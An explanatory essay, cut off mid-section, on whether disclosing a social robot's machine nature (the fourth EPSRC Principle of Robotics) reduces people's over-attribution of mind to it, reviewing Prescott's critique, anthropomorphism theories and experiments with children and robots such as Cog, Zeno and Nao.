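# Can telling people that a robot is a machine stop them from over-attributing a mind to it?

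## What is machine-nature transparency, and what is it meant to prevent?

Machine-nature transparency means making it plain to users that a robot is a manufactured machine. It is one proposed safeguard for social robots, which people treat partly as they would a living partner. These robots talk, turn towards a speaker or respond to touch, and they serve as toys, companions and helpers in care homes. People often speak of them, and sometimes behave towards them, as though they had thoughts and feelings, and transparency is meant to prevent the harm this could do. Some lawmakers have since adopted similar disclosure duties, but critics such as the psychologist Tony Prescott doubt that knowing a robot is a machine determines how people see it.

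The phrase goes back to the fourth of the five Principles of Robotics, which a group of experts drafted in Britain in 2010.

### How the Principles came about

In September 2010 two British public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to a retreat on robotics. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the councils feared the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Nobody had asked the guests for a document, but the academics among them wanted something to show for their time, so everyone present spent much of the final day writing one.

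The technology lawyer Lilian Edwards was there and described the drafting in a blog post at the end of that week, *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010). The group had been discussing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which bind the robot. Edwards credits the roboticist Alan Winfield with the idea that laws should instead bind the people who design, buy and use robots, since those people can understand a law. She wrote three such laws on the back of an envelope. Two more, on transparency and attribution, came out of the group work that followed, in which she singles out a sub-group that included Winfield and Bryson. Her post already includes the worry behind the transparency law, that robots could increasingly deceive unwary people, such as dementia patients, into believing that the robots are alive.

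The EPSRC published the rules online in 2011, and they appeared in print as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), *Principles of robotics*. The first rule is against designing robots mainly as weapons, except for national security. The second makes humans the responsible agents, the third classes robots as products that must be safe and secure, and the fifth is that every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

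Each rule has a semi-legal version and a plain one, and the two versions of the fourth rule differ in substance. In the semi-legal version, robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users (people more easily misled or harmed, such as young children or someone with dementia). Instead, "their machine nature should be transparent". The plain version omits transparency and requires only that nobody use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit such users. A maker could satisfy the plain version by keeping the illusion but not using it to exploit them. Boden and colleagues admit that they found this rule the hardest to express.

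Their commentary on it starts with the possible benefits of robot toys, which could give pleasure, comfort and a form of companionship to people who lack the space, health, time or money for a pet. But once a user has grown attached, a manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires, and the owner or the family would pay to meet them. For example, a robot puppy might "get sad" without a monthly subscription.

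Boden and colleagues think it is acceptable, and sometimes desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who owns or meets it can find out what it really is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They compare finding this out to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, and raise the possibility of visible bar-codes or a register that lists each robot's functions.

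This demand is modest, because a bar-code informs only the people who scan it. A daughter who buys a robot cat for her father can look it up, but a father with dementia probably cannot, and he is the sort of user the rule is supposed to protect. Boden and colleagues describe the curtain as a way to remind consumers that robot intelligence is artificial, but a register doesn't remind people who never consult it.

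The Principles have no legal force, but British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates them. Bryson notes that the standard lists both deception (intended or not) and anthropomorphism as hazards. Its successor, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), also counts psychological and social hazards as ethical hazards. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that participants in a 2016 workshop re-examined the Principles and unanimously concluded that they needed amending.

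### Why Bryson wanted the rule

The councils came to the retreat hoping to calm fears about robots. According to Bryson, the concern about deception came from the participants, and the academics among them were unanimous about it. They had all seen people become confused about what a robot is. They thought the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots, combined with many people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines.

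Bryson's concern is that companies or governments could exploit that eagerness by presenting a robot as responsible for human lives or values, or even as a surrogate for them. If the public blames a badly made robot for the damage it does, the manufacturer escapes responsibility. In her household examples, an owner might hire a house sitter so that the robot will not be lonely, or a family might treat the robot as a pet or a trusted relative and forget that it can transmit what it hears. Private information could then end up on a company's servers without anybody having planned it.

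Some roboticists object that their robots work only by deceiving. They say a companion robot has to seem like company to make a person less lonely, and therefore less depressed. Bryson treats this as a question for experiment. She doubts that emotional engagement requires deception, given how strongly people engage with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no mind. If experiments showed that it did, one could weigh the benefits of deception against its drawbacks.

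Her reply is plausible, but if people can become attached to things they know to be mindless, then knowing that a robot is a machine may not stop them from becoming attached to it. The manufacturer in the official commentary exploits this attachment. Transparency would protect such owners only if it also made them sceptical of claims about what the robot needs.

Other critics complain that the principle rules out robots ever being more than ordinary machines. Bryson answers that a robot is an artefact by definition, because somebody made it. If AI one day changed what a machine can be, telling users about the machine's new nature would still satisfy the principle.

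### Over-attribution and its neighbours

Over-attribution means crediting a robot with mental capacities it does not have. The owner who hires the house sitter over-attributes because she believes an empty house will make the robot lonely.

Anthropomorphism is broader. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) describes it as the tendency to give nonhuman agents, real or imagined, humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) gives the everyday example of a fickle computer. Few people who call a laptop fickle believe that it changes its mind. Much anthropomorphism therefore involves no mistake, including giving a robot a name or calling it "she". But Waytz and colleagues point out that seeing an agent as humanlike can still affect whether people hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral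 care. Bryson's worries about the blamed robot and the lonely robot are examples of these two effects, respectively.

Psychologists usually find that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). In the questionnaire that *Mind Perception in HRI* adapts, agency includes memory, self-control, planning and thought, while experience includes hunger, fear, pain, joy and embarrassment. People credit a robot vacuum cleaner with agency if they think it planned its way round the chairs, and with experience if they think it hurt itself falling down the stairs.

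People attribute agency to machines far more readily than they attribute experience. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* summarises the original survey behind these two dimensions, in which participants compared 13 characters. They rated the robot below adult humans on both dimensions, with an especially large gap in experience. The explanation in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* is that people expect a machine to compute, plan and carry out tasks, but regard feeling as a defining feature of humanity.

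The two dimensions also differ in how easy it is to identify over-attribution. A robot vacuum cleaner may compute a route, so whether "it planned this" is false depends on how much the word "planned" implies. Pain is a clearer case because the Principles assume that a robot's emotions are an illusion. On that assumption, any sincere belief that a robot is in pain is over-attribution.

### What people can learn about a robot, and what might change

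"Making its machine nature plain" can mean three different things. Status disclosure means telling people, through a label or a nurse, that the robot is a machine and not a living being. Capacity disclosure means telling them which mental capacities the robot lacks, for example that it has no feelings and will not miss them when they leave. Disclosure of workings means showing them how the robot selects its actions or who controls it, perhaps by displaying the rule that made it turn its head or by revealing an operator in the next room.

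Each can happen without the others. A person may know that a robot is a machine and still suppose that it can be sad. The wording of the fourth principle mostly concerns the robot's status as a machine. The commentary goes further, suggesting that users should perhaps learn what the robot was "really" for. A register of functions might also cover some capacities, but neither would explain to a user why the robot has just looked at her.

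Disclosure might change what people believe about the robot, what they feel in its presence, or how they treat it, and these effects also need separating. Edoardo Datteri (2025), who works on the philosophy of human-robot interaction, argues that a person attributes a mental state to a robot if and only if he believes the robot is in that state. Someone who thinks the robot wants to kill him may shout, run away or stand in silence, but he makes the same attribution in each case.

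Other researchers hold that people can attribute mental states without taking any view on whether those states are real. They cite an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers described moving geometrical shapes in terms of beliefs and desires. Datteri would say that viewers who use such words without believing them have not attributed anything. The dispute is partly about what "attribute" means, but his usage suits the present question because over-attribution is an error, and a person has to believe something to be in error. For example, someone who coos at a robot seal while believing it has no mind is not mistaken about the robot.

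Three kinds of disclosure and three kinds of effect make nine pairs, and a finding about one pair does not carry over to another. Suppose children who hear "this robot has no feelings" give it lower scores for feelings. That result is about capacity disclosure and belief. It doesn't tell us whether the same children would mind shutting the robot in a cupboard, or whether a label saying "machine" would have lowered the scores.

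### How researchers measure mind attribution

Most studies ask people directly, often with a rating scale. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a robot called George had abilities such as experiencing fear and making plans. Such scales can detect small shifts, but a single answer is ambiguous. A 3 for fear might mean that the participant thinks George feels a little fear, is unsure whether he feels any, or is speaking loosely. Answers also don't always divide neatly into agency and experience. In the first George experiment they formed three clusters, and the researchers got those two dimensions only by setting the analysis to produce two.

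Forced-choice questions avoid the vague middle of the scale. *Mind Perception in HRI* had participants compare a friendly and a neutral style of robot behaviour and pick, for each capacity, the style that reflected it better. If a participant picks the friendly style for 3 of the 11 experience items, the neutral style gets the other 8. The totals rank the two styles, but they can't show whether anyone over-attributes a mind to the robot, because even a participant who is certain that no robot feels hunger has to pick one of the styles for hunger.

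A yes-or-no question about whether a robot has a mind has a different gap, since it leaves no room for people who do not know. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, gave 66 Swedish-speaking adults that third option:

| Do robots have thoughts and intentions? | No | Don't know | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots | 71.2% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Robots in principle, including future ones | 51.5% | 30.3% | 18.2% |

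Only three people in this pilot said yes about today's robots, though it used a convenience sample (median age 27) and the question deliberately left out feelings. If that result is roughly typical, a notice saying "this is a machine" has little to correct in what most adults will say when asked. It would have to influence undecided people, vulnerable users (whom such samples rarely include), or reactions that a direct question does not reveal.

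People can also accept a statement without quite believing it. Datteri imagines a man who sees a dog in his living room. His doctor tells him that he is hallucinating, and he agrees to go to hospital while in some sense still believing in the dog. Similarly, someone who has just read a notice about a robot might tick "no feelings" without fully believing it. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues tried to test for this by having participants reflect on 15 claims about minds and machines and then answer again about robots in principle. Of the 34 who had said no, 31 said no again, and the other groups changed their answers about as rarely. The researchers take this as a tentative sign of real belief, though they concede that the exercise was short and generic.

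Researchers can also observe people's behavior, or record their reaction times and brain activity. These measures may detect a response that a person would reject on reflection. Datteri notes that the same person may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms, then deny that it has a mind after thinking about it. But the same behavior is consistent with many beliefs. A visitor may handle a robot gently because she thinks it can feel, because it looks expensive, or because its owner is standing next to her.

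Whether people appear to attribute a mind to a robot can depend on how researchers measure it. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and traced some of the conflicting findings to differences between self-reports and non-verbal behaviour or neural data. The thesis *Robots as mirrors of the self* reports a similar mismatch between children's explicit statements about robots and their brain scans.

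## Why might people see a mind in something they know is a machine?

A rule that only informs people may achieve little if they can deny that a robot has a mind and still respond to it as though it had one. Tony Prescott, a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, raised this problem in a short commentary on the Principles.

### Prescott's argument

Much of the commentary is about what robots are. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, points out that the Principles first call robots "multi-use tools" and later "just tools", which leaves no room for a robot that is both a tool and a companion. He also doubts that anyone can rule out real emotions or intelligence in future machines. His argument about perception is separate, and it could hold even if no robot ever had a mind. He does not number its steps, but they run roughly like this:

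1. The Principles assume that people will see a robot as a tool as long as its makers show it plainly for what it is.
2. Human brains are strongly social, and very crude cues are enough to make people see intentions, motives and even emotions in a thing.
3. A person can take several attitudes to the same thing at once. Seeing a robot as a manufactured object need not stop her from also seeing it as an agent with goals.
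4. People may therefore anthropomorphise a robot however obvious it is that somebody manufactured it.
5. Transparency is then one influence among many on how people see and treat robots, and "it may be naïve to assume that it will be a decisive one".

Prescott gives two examples of how crude the cues can be. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film of moving shapes took them for "animated beings, chiefly persons", and the Tamagotchi, a digital pet with a flat, simply animated figure, gave its owners a compelling urge to look after it. A robot that turns its head towards a speaker offers far more cues than either. The film's viewers saw the shapes as beings even though they knew, without being told, that they were watching shapes.

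A person can hold several attitudes towards a robot at once. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "stances" describes different ways of looking at a thing to explain or predict what it does. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) illustrates them with robots. Someone who expects a robot to fall over if it tips too far is taking the physical stance. If she remarks that engineers gave it a face that imitates a smile, she is taking the design stance, and if she thinks it is listening because it wants to help, she is taking the intentional stance. In 2006 Robbins and Jack added a phenomenal stance, which means treating a thing as capable of conscious experience.

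In Dennett's intentional stance, one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, works out what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This can work whether or not the thing has a mind. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* illustrates this with a cartoon in which Donald Duck angrily chases two chipmunks who are after his pancakes. Viewers understand what Donald wants without believing that he exists.

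Prescott accepts this. He says that a person can take the intentional stance, or even the phenomenal stance, towards the moving shapes without being deceived, much as a theatre audience suspends disbelief. So when he writes that people will "see" robots as having minds, "see" covers both sincerely believing that robots have minds and treating them as if they do in order to follow the action.

Prescott declares that he is a director of Consequential Robotics, which develops companion and assistive robots. A strict rule on deceptive design could restrict what such a company sells, but his argument doesn't obviously favour the industry. If plainly labelling robots as machines doesn't stop people from seeing minds in them, a regulator might reasonably conclude that the robots' eyes and voices should be restricted too.

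### What robots are and how people see them

Prescott adapts an earlier analysis by Kahn and colleagues to set out four ways in which the facts about robots and people's perceptions of them could combine:

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having psychological capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are just tools | I. People get this right unless deceptive design misleads them. The ethical issues are the responsibilities of makers and users, and the risk of deception. | II. People may see significant capacities in robots, however transparent the machine nature is. They may value what feels like a relationship, or think that a robot can suffer when it cannot. |
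| Robots have some significant psychological capacities | III. People overlook those capacities. They may treat something that can suffer as a tool, or create a new class of such beings without realising it. | IV. People recognise those capacities and have to live alongside new kinds of psychologically significant beings. |

According to Prescott, the Principles address only cell I. Their drafters assumed that robots are tools, which leaves out the whole bottom row. They also blamed deceptive design when a user sees a robot as something other than a tool, which leaves out cell II.

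The dispute about transparency is between the two cells in the top row, where the robot has no mind. These cells differ only in what people would think of the robot if nobody misled them. Researchers can investigate that with experiments, without settling what future machines could become. Cells III and IV are outside the dispute because a person in cell IV who credits a robot with a capacity it has is not over-attributing, and the danger in cell III is under-attribution.

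Cell II still mixes two different things. Prescott's examples include Japanese owners who mourned their Aibo robot dogs, and a proposal in a South Korean robot ethics charter to make it illegal to damage robots deliberately. He expects some bonds with robots to resemble people's bonds with cars or phones, and others to be more like those with pets or other people. He imagines growing attached to a companion robot, whatever it looks like, because it can remember and talk about their shared experiences.

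An owner can mourn a robot dog without believing that it ever felt anything, just as she can miss an old car. But if she thinks the dog suffered when its battery failed, she has over-attributed a mind to it, which is an error that transparency is meant to prevent. Only owners who make this error are clear counterexamples to the Principles, and we cannot tell how many do just from knowing that people mourn.

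### The motives behind anthropomorphism

Prescott attributes our tendency to see minds in machines to our social brains but says little about how the process works. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and a notice that a robot is a machine could make more difference under some than under others.

*On seeing human* explains anthropomorphism with one factor about knowledge and two about motivation. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo call the first elicited agent knowledge, meaning how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply. People know a great deal about other people, and they use that knowledge when they have no better explanation for what a thing is doing. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, describe this as the same kind of inductive reasoning people use elsewhere. The two motivational factors are effectance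 motivation, the wish to explain and understand what other agents do, and sociality motivation, the wish for company.

Experiments support both motives. In five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that people anthropomorphised more when their wish for mastery was strengthened, for example by making a nonhuman agent seem less predictable. In three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), both chronically lonely people and people whom the researchers had made to feel lonely were more inclined to see nonhuman agents such as gadgets and pets as humanlike.

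Suppose a lonely widower has a robot cat that meows at odd moments. On this theory, a label reading "this is a machine" could help a little by giving him a relevant fact. But the label doesn't explain why the cat just meowed, whereas "it wants attention" does. If his daughter shows him that the cat meows when a sensor detects his arm moving, he has a competing explanation and can predict the cat more easily. Neither the label nor the demonstration makes him less lonely, though.

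The theory therefore supports Prescott's claim that transparency is one influence among several. It also suggests that explaining how a robot works should reduce over-attribution more than saying that it is a machine, and that both should work less well for lonely people, who are among the most likely buyers of a companion robot. These are extrapolations, because the studies of loneliness and unpredictability did not test disclosure. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo developed the theory to explain why people anthropomorphise on some occasions and not on others, so it does not imply that anthropomorphism is inevitable.

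### Mindless social responses

Another explanation doesn't require people to believe that the machine is humanlike. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly" apply social rules and expectations to computers. For example, participants applied gender stereotypes to computers and treated them with politeness and reciprocity.

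The participants were adults with plenty of computer experience, and when the experimenters asked them afterwards, they denied thinking of computers as human. Nass and Moon believed them and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. They used the term "ethopoeia" for responding to a thing as if it were human while knowing that it doesn't warrant such treatment.

Byron Reeves and Nass had an evolutionary explanation for this. For almost all of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other humans, produced rich social behaviour. Brains evolved quick, automatic reactions to it, and a computer that praises someone for good work triggers the same reactions. They wrote that this held for every group they had tested, whatever people's age or knowledge. If they were right, telling people that a machine is a machine would do almost nothing to their automatic responses, which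 is a stronger conclusion than Prescott's.

The best-known experiment in this tradition, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, said the student had got 8 right, and praised its own teaching. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no face or voice. Half the students then evaluated it on the same machine, and the other half on an identical machine in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the rating, and the students did the same with the computer. The ten who answered on the same machine gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from the ten who answered on the other machine.

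Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and did not find the effect. Both groups' answers averaged 5.7. In the original study, answers given on the same machine also varied less, which the researchers had interpreted as a sign of polite dishonesty. Heyselaar did not find that difference either.

Heyselaar thinks novelty explains the change. The students of the early 1990s mostly used computers for word processing and email, so a computer that praised anything was strange to them. Earlier follow-ups with other technology had mixed results, and she suggests that people responded socially mainly when the technology was new, such as a voice-controlled car navigation system in 2005 or a lost robot asking for help in 2016. Studies of a text chatbot in 2003 and of robots in 2021 found no such effect.

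The 1994 difference could also have been partly luck, since each group had only ten people. Another possibility, which Heyselaar raises, is that people now assume all computers share data, in which case her participants may have been polite on both machines. Her two averages fit this explanation, since both are close to the 5.6 of the supposedly polite group in 1994 and well above the other group's 4.5. But they would also fit if her participants simply thought the computer taught well. She also tested only politeness, not the stereotypes or the reciprocity.

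Age may matter too. In *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer responded socially to computers, while older adults still did, particularly those between 43 and 51. Heyselaar's participants were 23 on average, so her null result may not apply to older people. The suggested cause is familiarity with social cues from computers. But people in their forties have usually spent more years with computers than people in their twenties, so this familiarity would have to come from something like growing up with machines that talk.

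We can learn little from either study about a robot with eyes and a voice. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. The same reasoning would apply to most social robots. Some researchers have also revised the theory. In the version that *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes, people who spend a lot of time with such machines gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them. On this view, a man who thanks his kitchen speaker may be following a habit he formed with speakers.

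The replication weakens the claim that everyone responds socially to computers all the time, but it gives little support to the idea that telling people a robot is a machine would help. The students in 1994 knew as well as those in 2022 that a computer is a machine. If the effect was real and has since faded, it faded through years of exposure to computers, since knowing they were machines had not prevented it.

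### Implicit and explicit anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon relied on people's answers to an experimenter's questions. Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues suggest in *Model of dual anthropomorphism* that this was a mistake, because people may have been embarrassed to admit that they saw a computer as humanlike, or may not have been aware of it.

Their alternative draws on theories that divide thinking into two types of process. Type 1 processes are automatic, usually fast, and don't require working memory, while Type 2 processes are slower and need both mental capacity and motivation. Złotowski and colleagues propose that a Type 1 process classifies a robot as humanlike, which they call implicit anthropomorphism. A Type 2 process may then correct that impression and produce a considered judgment, which they call explicit anthropomorphism. Someone could hold both the impression and the judgment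 at once but report only the judgment.

They tested the idea with 40 students in Japan. Each student hosted a *Jeopardy!*-style quiz with Robovie R2, a plainly mechanical robot with a head and arms, as the contestant. An assistant controlled the robot from the next room. It always got three questions right and two wrong. For half the students, it reacted emotionally to the results, raising its arms and calling out "Yippee" or lowering its head with an "Ohh". For the others, it said only that it understood. It then asked each student to rate its performance out of 100.

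After the game, the researchers told half the students that they would have to explain their questionnaire answers, to encourage reflection. They told the rest that their answers would be anonymous. To measure implicit anthropomorphism, they also flashed a picture of a robot for a tenth of a second, then had the students classify a silhouette as a human or an object. If a student unconsciously associated robots with people, the picture should have affected how accurately she recognised the human silhouettes.

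The results supported neither hypothesis. The researchers had expected the emotional reactions to affect both the questionnaires and the silhouette task, and the prospect of explaining oneself to affect only the questionnaires. That prospect had no significant effect on either. The emotional reactions raised scores for traits such as "sociable" from 3.1 to 3.7 out of 7 but made no significant difference to a separate scale of humanlikeness or to the silhouette task. The researchers had also expected the performance rating, which they treated as a sign of social behaviour, to be related to the silhouette task and not to the questionnaires, but it was unrelated to the silhouette task.

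The final form of the dual model is Złotowski and colleagues' attempt to explain a pattern they found afterwards. Among students who expected to remain anonymous, those who gave Robovie higher scores for humanlike traits also rated its performance higher, but this relationship was absent among students who expected to justify their answers. The researchers infer that the anonymous students reported their automatic impression even on a questionnaire, while the others replaced it with a considered one.

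This is thin support because each group had 20 students, the correlation in the anonymous group only just reached significance (p = .04), and the researchers analysed the two groups separately without reporting a test of the difference between them. They also concede that their silhouette task may not measure anthropomorphism at all, and that the model does not easily explain why emotional reactions changed the performance rating. A firmer result is that a few gestures and exclamations changed how students judged an obvious machine. They rated the emotional robot's performance at 73 and the unemotional one's at 64, although both had given the same answers.

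The model offers an explanation for how people treated ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that played a psychotherapist. Students and researchers from its author's laboratory talked to it at length, although they knew it was a program. The psychologist Gabriella Airenti concludes that people can act towards a thing as if it had mental states without believing that it does. Złotowski and colleagues agree that ELIZA's users did not explicitly believe it had a mind, but think that implicit anthropomorphism produced their behaviour.

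An automatic impression of a mind may not count as over-attribution. Datteri counts only beliefs as attributions, and an impression that a person would reject on reflection is arguably not a belief. If so, ELIZA's users made no error for disclosure to correct. But the impression could still do harm if it made an owner more willing to pay for the robot puppy's subscription.

If the model is right, a notice mainly affects people's considered judgment, and only if they are able and motivated to reflect. This would be a problem for the fourth principle, because a person with dementia may be least able to correct a first impression and may also forget the notice.

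Other researchers think it takes effort to see a robot as humanlike. Bhatti and Robert cite long-term studies suggesting that people find it tiring to keep treating a humanoid robot as humanlike and gradually start treating it as a machine. If so, some over-attribution would fade on its own, and a notice would matter most in the first days of ownership. Bhatti and Robert also say they struggled to find any studies of robots that establish when anthropomorphism is automatic and when it is deliberate, so nobody can yet say which account fits a particular owner and robot.

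### How much follows from the argument

Prescott makes two claims of different strength. His abstract refers to evidence that people will treat robots as more than tools "regardless of" how transparent their machine nature is, and cell II of his table has similar wording. This implies that transparency makes no difference. His conclusion that transparency is not "decisive" is much weaker and easier to defend. Suppose that 40 in 100 owners of a robot dog think it gets lonely, and that a clear explanation reduces this to 15. Transparency would not have been decisive, but it would have been well worth requiring.

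The weaker claim may not trouble the drafters of the Principles much either. They required that a robot's machine nature be transparent, which one can defend as a minimum without assuming it is enough. Bryson herself expects people to engage emotionally with things they know to be mindless. Prescott's first step is therefore his interpretation of the Principles, not something written in them.

His evidence also can't support the stronger claim. Everyone who watched the film could see that the figures were only moving shapes, so there was no comparison group without that knowledge. The viewers' responses show that people describe shapes as persons despite knowing what they are, but not how much more they would have attributed to the shapes if they hadn't known.

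Knowing that a robot is a machine may affect whether people see a mind in it. The framework in *Seeing Minds in Others* starts with people's beliefs about whether an agent has a mind, which they form from experience and existing knowledge. Someone who doubts that a machine acts intentionally is less likely to take the intentional stance and more likely to explain its behaviour by its design. Prescott and Robillard themselves cite an experiment in which children more often called a robot "like a machine" after seeing an operator press a button on its chest.

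Another limitation of the film is that viewers mostly saw goals and motives in it. A person can see a triangle as chasing a circle without supposing that the triangle would mind being hurt. Prescott cites a 2010 study by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, who found that people were more willing to attribute intentional states, such as beliefs, to robots than feelings. Prescott takes this as evidence that people have a sophisticated view of robots as more than machines but less than human. But the finding also limits how much the film can support his argument. The robot puppy in the official commentary makes money by seeming sad, and people's readiness to see goals in moving shapes doesn't establish that they would readily believe the puppy is sad.

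One explanation for Huebner's result is that people connect feeling with living bodies. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* argues that laypeople locate conscious experience in the body, particularly a living body, so they should be less willing to ascribe it to silicon. If so, status disclosure could work better than Prescott expects, at least against beliefs about feelings, because telling people the robot isn't alive removes the reason for believing that it feels. Disclosure would help people who are unsure whether a robot seal is an animal, but most adults already know that it isn't and would learn nothing from being told.

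Some philosophers doubt that goals and feelings can be separated so neatly. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* argues that willing and intending are themselves experiences, so a person who perceives an action as intended already perceives, perhaps implicitly, someone who has experiences. This would make the moving shapes more relevant to feelings than they first appear. The argument is hard to reconcile with Huebner's finding if it describes what people believe, but it could still be true of how a robot seems to them in the moment, which a survey question may not capture.

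*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* notes that people also vary in how much agency and experience they see in the same robot. A low average can therefore hide a few owners who sincerely believe that their robot is sad. To find out whether telling these owners that it is a machine would change their minds, researchers would need to vary what people know while keeping the robot the same, and ask about feelings separately from goals.

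## What happens when children are told that a robot cannot think or feel?

Most experiments that kept a robot the same and varied what people learned about it have involved children. Children are a demanding test because they are especially inclined to see objects as humanlike. The early studies found almost no effect, which seemed to support Prescott's stronger claim, but a Dutch experiment in 2020 found some very large effects.

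### Early studies that found little effect

In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues describe how 60 children, mostly aged 8 to 13, met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the summer of 2001. Kismet was a head with doll's eyes and paper ears that babbled like an infant. Cog was a humanoid torso that turned towards people and copied their arm movements. Cog's chief developer, Brian Scassellati, thought it wrong to let children go home believing that Cog was alive. After 30 of the children had each played with Cog, he explained how it worked, showed them its computers and the screens displaying what its cameras picked up, and let them control its movements.

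This had "very little visible effect". A nine-year-old the researchers call Blair had earlier said that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After controlling it herself, she said it felt more alive, perhaps because she had been able to move it. She also thought losing the use of an arm had hurt Cog's feelings. An eight-year-old boy arrived when Kismet was broken, so a roboticist explained how it worked and told him that its parts were made and not grown. The boy decided Kismet was asleep with its eyes open, like his father.

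Turkle and colleagues compare the explanation to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. The child may accept this and still think it has nothing to do with the friendship. The comparison also suggests why the demonstration failed. The friend does have feelings, and learning how her brain works gives the child no reason to doubt them. Similarly, a child can learn how Cog sees and moves without learning that it feels nothing.

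The study was exploratory and had no comparison group of children who did not see the demonstration. The researchers also mention a few children who from the start had treated the robots as objects to figure out, and the demonstration strengthened that attitude.

Bumby and Dautenhahn let children watch someone program a robot and explained how it worked. According to the summary in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), the children still credited the robot with feelings and free will. But Bumby and Dautenhahn collected these answers in group discussions, which they reported may have influenced what the children said.

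*Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, by Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, did use a comparison group. In the study, 22 children aged 3 to 7 played with Tega, a fluffy robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. Another experimenter introduced Tega to some children as a new friend ("You two are going to play a game together") and to others as a thing ("You are going to play a game with it"). The two groups' answers to a questionnaire about the robot did not differ. Across both groups, 74% said the robot could think, 70% said it could be sad, and everyone who answered said it could be happy.

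The machine introduction barely counted as disclosure, because it changed a few words but didn't tell the children what the robot was or what it lacked. The robot then asked every child about their favourite colour. The researchers also tested few children and asked mostly yes-or-no questions, so they could have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

Kory Westlund and colleagues did find some differences in where the children looked, but the differences were in opposite directions. While viewing odd pictures with the robot, children in the machine group looked at it 46% of the time, compared with 34% in the friend group. During the robot's third turn in a sorting game, the friend group looked at it more, 49% of the time compared with 20%. The researchers suggest that a machine was more of a novelty during the pictures, and that children looked at a friend more during the game because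 the game involved more conversation. But they made many comparisons using only 19 videos, so chance could also explain both results.

### Seeing someone press the button

Prescott himself helped run an experiment in which disclosure seemed to work, at least for younger children. In *You made him be alive*, Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017) showed 72 children Zeno, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall with a face that can smile or look sad. Some children rated Zeno before it had moved, others after watching an experimenter press a button on its chest to produce the expressions, and the rest after the experimenter secretly triggered the same expressions from a laptop. The rating scale ran from machine to person, where zero meant an even mix and positive scores meant more like a person.

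| Average rating | Robot stayed still | Visible button press | Hidden control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged six and under | 0.88 | −0.70 | 0.24 |
| Over six | −0.67 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

The button press made Zeno seem significantly more machine-like to the younger children than either alternative did. The differences were not significant among the older children, who already saw Zeno as slightly more machine than person and so may have learned little from the button. This could also help explain the result with Cog, since most of its visitors were over six.

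Each average for the younger children is based on only about 12 children, but Cameron and colleagues cite a similar finding by Somanader and colleagues. In that study, children aged four or five attributed fewer living properties to a mechanical-looking robot if they learned that a person was controlling it. Neither result establishes whether the children stopped attributing feelings to the robot.

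### Fourteen remarks about Nao

Van Straten and colleagues suspected that the earlier studies had given children the wrong information. To test capacity disclosure, they took five capacities from a philosophical account of what a machine would need to count as a person: intelligence, self-consciousness, emotion, an identity of its own, and an understanding of other people.

Researchers randomly divided 144 children aged 8 to 9, from six Dutch primary schools, into two equal groups. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. She explained to one group what Nao could not do, and talked to the other for about as long on a neutral, related subject. The robot said exactly the same things to both groups.

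When Nao asked about a favourite colour, for example, half the children heard that robots have no favourite things because machines don't like or dislike anything, while the others heard that there are more colours than anyone could think of. When Nao mentioned being happy after winning a match, the experimenter told the first group that the robot was made of plastic and wires and felt nothing, and told the second group about Dutch football fans dressing in orange.

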